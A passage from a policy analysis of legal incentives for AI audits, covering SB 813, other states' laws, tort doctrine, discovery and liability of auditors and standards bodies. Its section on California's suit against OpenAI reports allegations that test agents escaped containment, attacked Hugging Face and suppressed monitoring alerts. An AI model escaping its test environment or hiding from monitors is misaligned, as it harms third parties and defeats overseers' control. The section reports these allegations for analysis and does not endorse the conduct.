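Industry groups also opposed the bill, for different reasons, despite its offer of near immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies.

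McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and the committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. The text of 1 May gave certified developers a presumption of reasonable care, but no longer covered the companies using their models. A plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". Proof that a developer had ignored obvious dangers could now defeat the presumption, whereas under the March text that proof would have helped the family only if it showed intentional misconduct.

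The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption could encourage lawsuits and make trials more complex, with court staff time costing about $10,500 a day. The committee held the bill on 23 May over these costs, stopping it for the year.

In October Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. The January 2026 text contained no protection. Neither McNerney nor Fathom appears to have explained publicly why they dropped it. Opposition from victims' lawyers and the cost to the courts are both plausible reasons. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered developers a defence, now complained in the Senate's floor analysis that it lacked "clear incentives".

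An amendment for a hearing on 1 July added a much weaker provision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among changes made in response to feedback but did not name who had asked for it. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate approved the final text by 37 to 0. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Senate's final analysis listed only one opponent, BSA.

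### What the enacted clause does

Section 8898.4(b) of SB 813 applies when someone claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. The fact that an audit was done "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The clause stops a developer from claiming that an audit settles the case and makes it hard for a plaintiff to argue that the audit is irrelevant. It may otherwise change little, because courts often consider evidence about industry standards anyway. The lawyers writing for Mondaq find the clause's exact meaning unclear but think a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

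The clause covers audits that went badly as well as ones the developer passed. If an auditor warned that a model's safeguards were weak and the developer released it unchanged, the family in the hospital example could use the audit to show that the developer knew about the danger. A report from a firm that isn't an IVO could also count if the firm followed the right sort of standard.

It is hard to tell which standards those are. The July text referred to standards "published" under the law, when the bill still created a commission to write them. Legislators later removed the commission and changed the word to "identified". The enacted law tells a state agency to identify and consider existing standards, which may include those written by AI companies, when it writes the criteria for IVOs. A developer might argue that its own guidelines count if the agency has considered them. A court could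 reasonably reject that argument, but the agency could prevent the dispute by publishing a definite list.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but the agency has until 1 May to publish its criteria for IVOs. An audit in February might therefore take place before the state has identified any standard for it to follow.

BSA worried mainly that the clause could make voluntary audits a "de facto expectation". Under the law, a company isn't liable solely because it failed to follow one of the standards, but a plaintiff could still combine that failure with other evidence of carelessness. Mondaq's lawyers advise companies to decide deliberately whether to have an audit and to document the decision, which would at least give a company that declined one a record to show a jury.

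### Other states

Several other states have linked legal protection to outside standards, usually without requiring an outside auditor. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares their laws and bills. The main ones differ in what they require and whom they protect against:

| State | What a company must do | What it gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
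| Texas, HB 149 | Follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised one | An affirmative defence | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 205 as passed in 2024 | Follow a similar framework | An affirmative defence against the attorney general | A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards |
| Illinois, SB 3502 and SB 3590; Maryland, HB 712; Vermont, H 792 | Developers test and audit their systems and send the attorney general a data sheet; deployers adopt a risk framework | A safe harbour from product liability suits | Bills, all pending when Fryc wrote |
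| Washington, HB 2157 | Follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | A presumption of compliance with the bill's own rules | Bill, pending when Fryc wrote |

The 2026 sessions in Maryland, Vermont and Washington are over, and bills that failed there would have to start again in 2027. Illinois legislators can still pass theirs until a new General Assembly takes office in January.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so its defence protects a company against the state but not against an injured person who sues for negligence. The family in the hospital example could still sue a developer in Texas. A company can also use the defence after finding a violation through its own internal review.

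The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills would affect victims much more, because they apply to product liability suits. Their data sheets would give the attorney general useful information, including the system's intended uses, its training data, the risks the developer foresaw and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. But the developer would only have to test and audit "consistent with industry best practices". If most developers run weak tests, a weak test might earn the protection. The early versions of SB 813 at least required a certificate from a state-approved body.

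A developer sells the same model nationwide, but one state's legal protection doesn't apply in the others. Different states may also want different audits. TechNet made this argument against SB 813, citing another IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. States could address this by accepting each other's audits, although a developer could then look for the state with the easiest ones.

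### When protection is worth an audit

A simple calculation shows how much protection it takes to attract a developer. Let L be the developer's expected liability without an audit, and r the share of it that the audit removes. M is what the developer gains in the market from being audited, such as extra customers. A is the cost of the audit. F is the expected cost of its findings reaching plaintiffs, who could use them in court. The developer gains by joining if

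rL + M > A + F

Suppose L is $100 million, M and A are $5 million each, and F is $10 million. These figures and the values of r below are invented.

| Legal effect | r | Benefits (rL + M) | Costs (A + F) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 1 | 105 | 15 | 90 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 0.4 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Relevant evidence | 0.05 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

With these figures, the developer breaks even when r is 0.1. An audit that counts only as evidence has an r below that, while one that creates a presumption has an r of 0.4, well above it. That may be too high for a presumption as weak as SB 813's, but the developer would still join if r were 0.2.

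If one state granted complete immunity and accounted for 12% of the developer's liability, r would be 0.12 and the net gain would be only 2. A state acting alone may therefore have little influence on a national company unless it gives up all of its own residents' claims.

Changes other than legal protection could also make joining worthwhile. When r is 0.05, the developer would join if M rose above 10, perhaps because large customers began to insist on audits, or if F fell below 5. A legislature could lower F that far by keeping audit findings out of court, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

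Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access in 2026 even though the law offered them little protection in return. For those two companies, the benefits to reputation, customer trust or safety may already outweigh the drawbacks. That balance matters more for developers that have not given assessors access.

A legal reward is most attractive to the developers that expect the most liability, because the term rL is largest for them. If the reward is immunity and the other figures stay the same, a careless developer with an expected liability of 300 gains 290 by joining, while a careful one with an expected liability of 20 gains 10. The careless developer's stronger incentive to join is good if the standard forces it to improve, but if the standard is easy to meet, the state gives the most valuable protection to the company that least deserves it.

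### Care beyond the standard

Suppose a developer that has met the standard is considering extra monitoring, which would cost 4 and reduce its expected liability, before any protection, from 100 to 80. If protection removes a share r of its liability, the developer saves (1 − r) × 20. It saves 19 when r is 0.05 and 12 when r is 0.4, so the monitoring saves more than it costs in both cases. When r is 1, the developer is immune and saves nothing, so it would lose 4 by making its model safer, unless customers or the certifier cared about the difference.

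A real presumption protects a careful developer more than one that skipped an obvious precaution, because the family can point to the omission. It therefore preserves more of the incentive to take care than a fixed r of 0.4 suggests, since a fixed r assumes the same reduction in every claim. Immunity can weaken that incentive. The Judiciary Committee feared that companies using certified models would avoid looking for dangers, since knowing about a danger might make later harm look intentional.

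Supporters of legal protection can reply that the standard can change. If the monitoring works, the certifier can require it next year, and developers that refuse will lose their certificates. This is a good answer for precautions that outsiders know about. But developers' own engineers will often notice a problem first, and under full immunity their employer has no financial reason to fix it before the certifier finds out.

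A better argument for protection is that liability gives developers too little reason to be careful. Many victims never discover that AI contributed to their losses, and the largest disasters could bankrupt the company that caused them. Suppose a model causes expected harm of 300, but the developer expects to pay only 100. A precaution that costs 30 would prevent 60 of that harm but save the developer only 20 in liability, so the developer won't take it voluntarily.

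If the precaution is a condition of immunity, the developer will take it, because joining is still worthwhile even though the gain falls from 90 to 60. The precaution reduces total harm from 300 to 240, but victims' uncompensated losses rise from 200 to 240 because they can no longer recover anything from the developer.

The state could fix this by making certified developers pay into a compensation fund. If the developer paid 50, uncompensated losses would fall to 190 and the developer would still gain 10 by joining. Victims might also get their money sooner than through a lawsuit. But the state would have to set the payment before knowing how much harm the model would cause, and developers would lobby to keep it low.

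### Limiting the protection

Protection also increases the temptation to look for a lenient certifier. In the example, immunity makes a certificate worth 100 in avoided liability and the audit costs 5, so a developer could easily pay a lenient certifier twice the normal fee. To deter this, Ball proposes that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if it loses its licence. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers that look unreliable. But with only about half a dozen frontier developers, removing one certifier could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Officials would hesitate to do that, just as governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms.

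Ball himself suggests a useful limit, with full protection only for harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers might get a presumption or no protection, so they could still be sued over the worst disasters. The threshold would be less help to someone who lost a relative in a smaller incident, because the developer would still have full protection.

For now, California's choice to treat audits as evidence is the safest, because auditors don't yet agree on how to test whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. A state that wanted to offer more could start with a presumption that covers only customers' misuse of the exact version the auditor examined. The audit should be at least as deep as AAL-2, with months of work and access to internal records. The presumption should lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly, and it shouldn't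 protect a developer that hid evidence from the auditor or ignored a serious warning.

Legislators can strengthen the protection later if audits turn out to predict which models cause harm. Weakening it would be much harder, because every certified developer would have a reason to lobby against the change, while most of the people it would help wouldn't yet know they were going to be harmed.

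## How standards and audit reports are used in court

SB 813 lets a court weigh an audit without accepting its conclusion, which is roughly how American courts already treat evidence about industry practice. How much an audit helps a developer therefore depends on the legal claim, what the auditor wrote and how the developer responded.

### Negligence and industry practice

Consider again the family of the patient who died after a criminal used a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers. To win a negligence case against the developer, they have to prove four things:

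- Duty: the developer had a legal obligation to take care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it analysed SB 813.
- Breach: the developer did less than a reasonable company in its position would have done.
- Causation: better safeguards would probably have prevented the death, and an attack like this was foreseeable.
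- Harm: the patient died.

A voluntary standard matters most in deciding whether a developer breached its duty of care. Few jurors know how hard a developer should try to break its own safeguards, so lawyers show them what other companies do or what a committee of experts recommended.

The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, so the owner could argue that it had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because radios were cheap and reliable and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device. He wrote that courts have the last word because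 there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law that judges often follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) gives the modern rule. Following an industry's custom is evidence that a company was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury can find otherwise in either case.

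If a standard requires the 300-request test of cyber safeguards described earlier, a developer that ran the test and passed has solid evidence to show the jury. The family might reply that the developer's engineers already knew of a trick the test didn't cover. A developer that knew about the standard but didn't run the test is in a much worse position, because the standard's existence shows that the precaution was known and practical. It could still win if it had used a better test and could explain why.

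A published standard isn't necessarily a custom, since the industry may ignore it. But following custom didn't protect the tug owners from liability, and even an ignored standard can show what experts thought a careful company should do. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey of the research organisation RAND warn in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers who don't use the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability.

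### Product liability

The family could also claim that the model was a defective product. In a strict product liability case, the jury judges the product and not the company's conduct. Under one of California's tests, once the family shows that the design contributed to the death, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Courts disagree about whether juries in such cases may hear evidence of industry practice. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver who had lost control of his pickup argued that it should have had electronic stability control as standard equipment. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Toyota and decided that juries may sometimes hear about industry custom when they weigh a design's risks and benefits. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a judge's decision not to let a jury hear that a scaffold met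 industry standards. Courts might therefore admit a clean audit as evidence in California but exclude it in Pennsylvania.

An audit can also help the family prove a design defect. If the auditor found that an extra filter blocked most attacks at little cost, and the developer left it out, the report shows that a safer design was available.

Courts have not resolved when an AI system counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later settled. Plaintiffs now often claim both negligence and product liability. Florida's suit against OpenAI has two counts of each, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

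### What an audit report can prove

The same report can help either side, depending on what the developer did after reading it:

| What happened before the attack | How the developer can use the report | How the family can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found nothing serious | The developer sought an outside check and passed | The auditor tested a different version, or never tried the criminal's method |
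| The auditor found a weakness, and the developer fixed it and retested | The developer acts on warnings | The fix was narrower than the auditor advised |
| The auditor found a weakness, and the developer released the model and recorded its reasons | It made a reasonable judgement, perhaps because another safeguard covered the gap | It knowingly accepted a risk to other people |
| The auditor found a weakness, and the developer ignored it | Hardly at all | The developer knew about the danger |

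Proof that a developer knew of a risk can greatly increase the damages it has to pay. California allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Consciously disregarding other people's safety can qualify. To win punitive damages from a company, a plaintiff generally has to show that a director, officer or senior manager was involved. If auditors sent their unredacted reports to the board, as Brundage and colleagues propose, directors could no longer claim they had not been told of the findings. This is a good reason to send the reports, though cautious company lawyers may object because of it.

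Courts restrict hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof that they are true, so neither side can simply give the jury a report as proof of everything in it. The family may be able to use an auditor's warning to show that the developer received it, but may still need an expert witness to prove that the warning was right. A developer that relies on a favourable report may have to call the auditor as a witness. The family's lawyers could then ask who chose the audit's scope, who paid for it and what the developer refused to show the auditor.

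Audits can matter even more before anyone sues. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, says that audits and disclosures could give people harmed by AI the proof they need to bring a claim, and could help developers show that their processes were defensible. But it also cites a warning from The Future Society, a non-profit, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits mainly to escape liability.

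### Discovery and privilege

Before a trial, in a process called discovery, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and give sworn testimony. A plaintiff can ask for the audit report, earlier drafts and the developer's comments on them, and can demand the auditor's notes. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets, but a company usually can't withhold a document just because it is embarrassing.

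Companies can withhold privileged documents. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. A separate rule protects work that lawyers and their consultants do because they expect a lawsuit. Neither fits an independent audit well, because a developer commissions one mainly for business reasons and wants outsiders to rely on it.

Two American data breach cases show when courts make a company give an investigator's report to the people suing it. After hackers stole the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because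 it would have commissioned a similar one without any lawsuit. In 2015 a court had let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation meant to help its lawyers, because Target had run a separate, ordinary investigation as well.

Companies have learned from such rulings to put less in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers who direct breach investigations often tell the investigators not to write a final report or put recommendations in writing. This makes it harder for the company's engineers to learn what went wrong and for insurers to learn which defences work.

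An AI developer could likewise have its law firm hire the evaluator, limit the work to questions unlikely to reveal problems, and receive any bad findings by phone instead of in writing. From 2029, AB 1405's rules on written reports and record-keeping will make this harder for audits of compliance with California law, but not for most other tests. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets Anthropic redact legally privileged material, so conducting an incident review through lawyers might keep it out of METR's reports.

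### Proposals to protect audits

A legislature could remove the temptation by keeping some audit findings out of court. Companies have long asked judges for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, but most courts have been reluctant to grant one. A California appeal court refused in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because only the state legislature can create a new privilege there.

Several existing laws could serve as models. California shields the records of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes, though patients can still get their own medical records. In aviation, a federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which give the board's view of the cause, out of suits for damages, but plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual reports. Schwarcz and his co-authors suggest a similar exchange for cybersecurity: the law would protect investigations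 whether or not a lawyer ran them, and companies would have to disclose specified technical facts.

The main objection to a privilege for audits is that victims would lose evidence they can't get elsewhere, since only the developer and its auditor see a model's internal tests. A developer might also put embarrassing documents into an audit to hide them. And the privilege may not produce many more audits. From 1993, a number of American states made companies' environmental audits privileged, but a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies audited more as a result. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed these privileges and instead offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

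If a state wants to protect AI audits, it should protect only the auditor's opinions and recommendations, and only when the developer fixes the problem by a set deadline. Test results, transcripts and incident logs should stay open to discovery. A developer that cites an audit in its own defence should lose the protection for the whole audit, because otherwise it could show the jury the favourable parts and withhold the rest.

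### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI will test several of these ideas, although it is not a negligence suit. The state filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the state's statements about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations.

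The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it puts on public models. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

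California's clearest measure of what OpenAI should have done is OpenAI's own policy. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring required by its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The state also cites OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. If those assurances misled people, OpenAI can't defend them by showing that its monitoring was as good as anyone else's.

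Whether OpenAI was reasonably careful matters more to the other claims. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk as one of OpenAI's allegedly unfair practices. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. An accepted standard for containing test agents would help a judge decide both points, but there isn't one yet.

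Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This resembles the tug owner's argument. If rivals' agents also escape despite good precautions, that is evidence that the problem is hard and that OpenAI was no more careless than anyone else. But *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that if all the labs monitor their tests too little, a court can still find the practice unreasonable.

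Both sides are already using outside evaluation. OpenAI cites independent reports as part of its "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. The state's figures for how many agents were involved in the attack match those METR published. The state also uses OpenAI's own disclosures that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing such disclosures can create legal risk, but so can withholding information. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

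After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California doesn't generally let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But OpenAI will probably want the judge to hear about its changes, since a court has less reason to order changes a company has already made.

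The state is seeking an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count many more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than the money.

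### Promises and testing in other suits

When a developer breaks its own safety rules, courts often treat the breach as evidence of carelessness but not as proof. This can put developers with ambitious safety rules at a disadvantage, because a promise of continuous monitoring gives plaintiffs more to quote than a promise of "appropriate measures". SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, though they can still choose vague wording. In the first dispute, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

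A promise might even create a duty the developer would not otherwise have. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", under which someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, usually if this made the danger worse or people relied on the protection. A developer that told hospitals it would watch for attacks on them and then stopped would be more exposed to this claim than one that had never offered.

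Plaintiffs have also begun to challenge the quality of testing. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, bring product liability and negligence claims in their *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google launch. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If there were an agreed minimum testing period, the jury in such a case could compare that week with it.

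In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The four non-profits in that article want a court to go further and stop five developers from building anything more capable than their best current models. If a judge accepted their argument that nobody can yet control such models, no existing audit would be a sufficient defence.

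No American court appears to have decided yet what tests a reasonable frontier developer must run.

### Tort law and catastrophic harm

Scholars disagree about whether lawsuits can make developers careful enough about the worst disasters. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because they can choose the right precautions themselves. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation.

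Judge Hand later gave a formula for negligence that shows the difficulty. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose better containment for test agents costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The containment then prevents $100 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the reduction is only one in 100,000, it prevents $10 million, and skipping it is reasonable. Experts could honestly disagree by a factor of ten about how much containment reduces the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

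A standard makes the jury's job easier, because the jury can ask whether the developer used the recommended containment without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But the standards body has to make that estimate instead, and it may get it wrong.

The developer's limited wealth is a separate problem. If it could pay at most $200 billion, the containment would reduce its expected liability by only $20 million, even if everyone accepted the one-in-10,000 figure, so it would save $30 million by skipping the containment. Insurance may not cover the rest. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the non-profits point out that Anthropic has told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

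In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts address this problem by imposing large punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the developer ignores $80 million of expected harm because it could never pay for it. If the same weakness also has a 1% chance of first causing a small incident that reaches court, an $8 billion award for that incident would add the missing $80 million to the developer's expected liability. The containment would then save the developer $100 million and be worth buying.

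The law would have to change a good deal for this to work. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants them to be available without either. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small incident did $10 million of damage, an $8 billion award would be 800 times the compensation. The jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

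Weil also argues for strict liability, because a developer could take every precaution known to the industry and still build something very dangerous. Under strict liability, developers would pay for harm however careful they had been, so an audit would lose most of its value as a defence to compensation claims. But developers and their insurers would have a stronger reason to want an accurate audit, since they would pay for whatever the auditor missed.

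Causation would still be hard to prove in either case. The hospital's attacker might have used three models from different companies, one of them running on a home computer with no logs, and might have succeeded without any of them. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the non-profits cite a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law helps most when a developer's own agents cause the damage, as at Hugging Face, and does little for victims who can't tell which model a criminal used.

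Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who are more optimistic about lawsuits, argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law can fill gaps while legislators are still working out rules, but that it has serious limits and can't replace regulation. This seems right. After an ordinary hacking case, courts can compare the developer's conduct with a good standard, and repeated cases would show where the standard was too weak. But after a catastrophe, there might be nobody able to pay the damages, and a ruling would come too late for the industry to learn from it.

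California's request for an injunction avoids some of these problems, because a judge can order a company to change dangerous practices without waiting for a disaster or estimating what one would cost. But the judge would have to say what safe testing requires. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would start a new argument about what is adequate, and a detailed order could be out of date within months.

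## Lawsuits against auditors and standards bodies

A person harmed by an AI model may be able to sue the auditor that approved it or the body that wrote the standard, as well as the developer. Plaintiffs are most likely to try this when the developer is bankrupt or a statute protects it, because the auditor may then be the only party they can collect damages from. American courts have disagreed for decades about when such claims should succeed.

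### Seals of approval

In March 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The shoes carried a seal from *Good Housekeeping*, which told readers it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry said she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had tested them carelessly or not at all.

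In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let a shopper sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation over shoes that carried its seal. Hearst took money for the use of the seal and wanted shoppers to rely on it, so it had to take ordinary care in issuing it, even though it had no contract with them. But the court refused to make Hearst liable regardless of fault. The seal implied that Hearst had examined samples, not every pair, so it might have to pay for a slippery design but not for a single badly made shoe. The court allowed the claim to go ahead without deciding whether Hearst had been careless.

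In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a reader sued the magazine over toxic shock syndrome, which she blamed on tampons it had advertised. The California Court of Appeal ruled against her because the magazine had only run the advertisement and had not endorsed the tampons.

An AI evaluator that lets a developer put "independently tested" on its sales page lends the developer its reputation, much as Hearst did. The evaluator would be safer publishing a narrow finding and forbidding the developer to use it in advertising.

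### Bodies that write standards

Most consumers have never heard of the committee that wrote a standard, so they can rarely claim they relied on it. Some courts have still held standards bodies responsible because whole industries relied on them.

William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. Blood banks couldn't yet test for the virus directly, but they could test for hepatitis B antibodies, a sign that a donor was at high risk. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set the industry's standards, had opposed such tests as unnecessary, too expensive and likely to waste good blood. The director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's hospital testified that it would have run the test if the association had recommended it.

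In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict that made the association pay $405,000, or 30% of the plaintiff's $1.35 million in damages. The association inspected and accredited its members. Blood banks, hospitals and patients depended on its judgement, and by 1983 there was ample evidence that blood could transmit AIDS. One judge dissented, arguing that the association worked much like a regulator and should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith. The majority replied that no government supervised the association and that its members had a financial interest in its decisions.

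In 1999 a California court refused to find that the same association owed a duty to another infected patient, although the case concerned its conduct during the same period. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), the patient mainly struggled to show that the association could have foreseen the harm. The court added that the association hadn't been careless in any case.

The standards body in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (Washington Court of Appeals, 2000) had clearer warning. The National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, published a standard that allowed a certain type of diving board on pools of a certain size. In 1974 a study it had commissioned found that the water wouldn't slow divers enough to keep them from hitting the bottom at dangerous speeds. The institute kept the standard and published a brochure telling divers to steer upwards as they entered the water. In 1991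 Shawn Meneely, who was 16, dived from one of these boards, broke his neck and was left paralysed.

A jury found a standards institute responsible for 60% of a diver's $11 million in damages, and the court upheld the verdict. Manufacturers had relied on the institute's standard, and the label on the diving board cited it. By setting safety rules for the industry, the institute had taken on a duty to warn divers once it knew the rules were dangerous.

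The same institute had escaped liability in a New Jersey case, *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), over a dive into the shallow end of a pool. The judge found that the danger existed whatever the institute did, and that the institute had not increased it. Together, the two cases could discourage a standards body from commissioning research or writing rules about the most dangerous subjects. Trade associations warned the Washington court that liability would have this effect. The court replied that it was holding the institute liable only because the institute had ignored a known risk.

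If researchers at an AI standards body find a way to defeat safeguards that meet its pass mark, the body should suspend the pass mark and warn customers within days. Doing so could protect both the body and the public. If developers run the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would have particular reason to worry about *Snyder*, because a plaintiff could say that it had rejected a safety test to save its members money.

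### Why financial auditors are harder to sue

Financial auditors have more protection from lawsuits by outsiders. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet without knowing who would read them. A finance company called Ultramares read one, lent the importer money and lost it.

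In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court decided that a lender couldn't sue a borrower's auditor for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Outsiders could still sue for fraud, including when an auditor did not genuinely believe its own report.

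California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors lost money in Osborne, a computer maker that went bankrupt months after its auditor approved its accounts. The court held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor knew that the client wanted the report to influence them or a specific group they belonged to. The court reasoned that the client is mainly to blame for false accounts and that investors can pay for their own checks. It also doubted that more liability would produce better audits, since auditors might avoid risky clients.

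Cardozo's fear applies strongly to AI, because thousands of companies may use one model. If an evaluator earned $1 million for a report, and 500 customers who read it each lost $10 million when the model failed, they could claim $5 billion. But *Ultramares* and *Bily* concerned financial losses, and courts are generally more willing to protect people who suffer physical injury. A bank that lost money after reading an audit of its chatbot would face the limits in *Bily*, while a patient injured in a cyberattack could cite *Snyder*.

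### The PIP breast implants

Certifiers can miss a fraud even when they do what their contract and the law normally require. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants worldwide. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, because European law required an outside body to approve the implants before sale. TÜV had to examine PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents, but it had no routine duty to test finished implants.

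PIP got approval for a medical-grade silicone gel and then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the evidence. TÜV never looked at business records or had implants tested. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt soon after.

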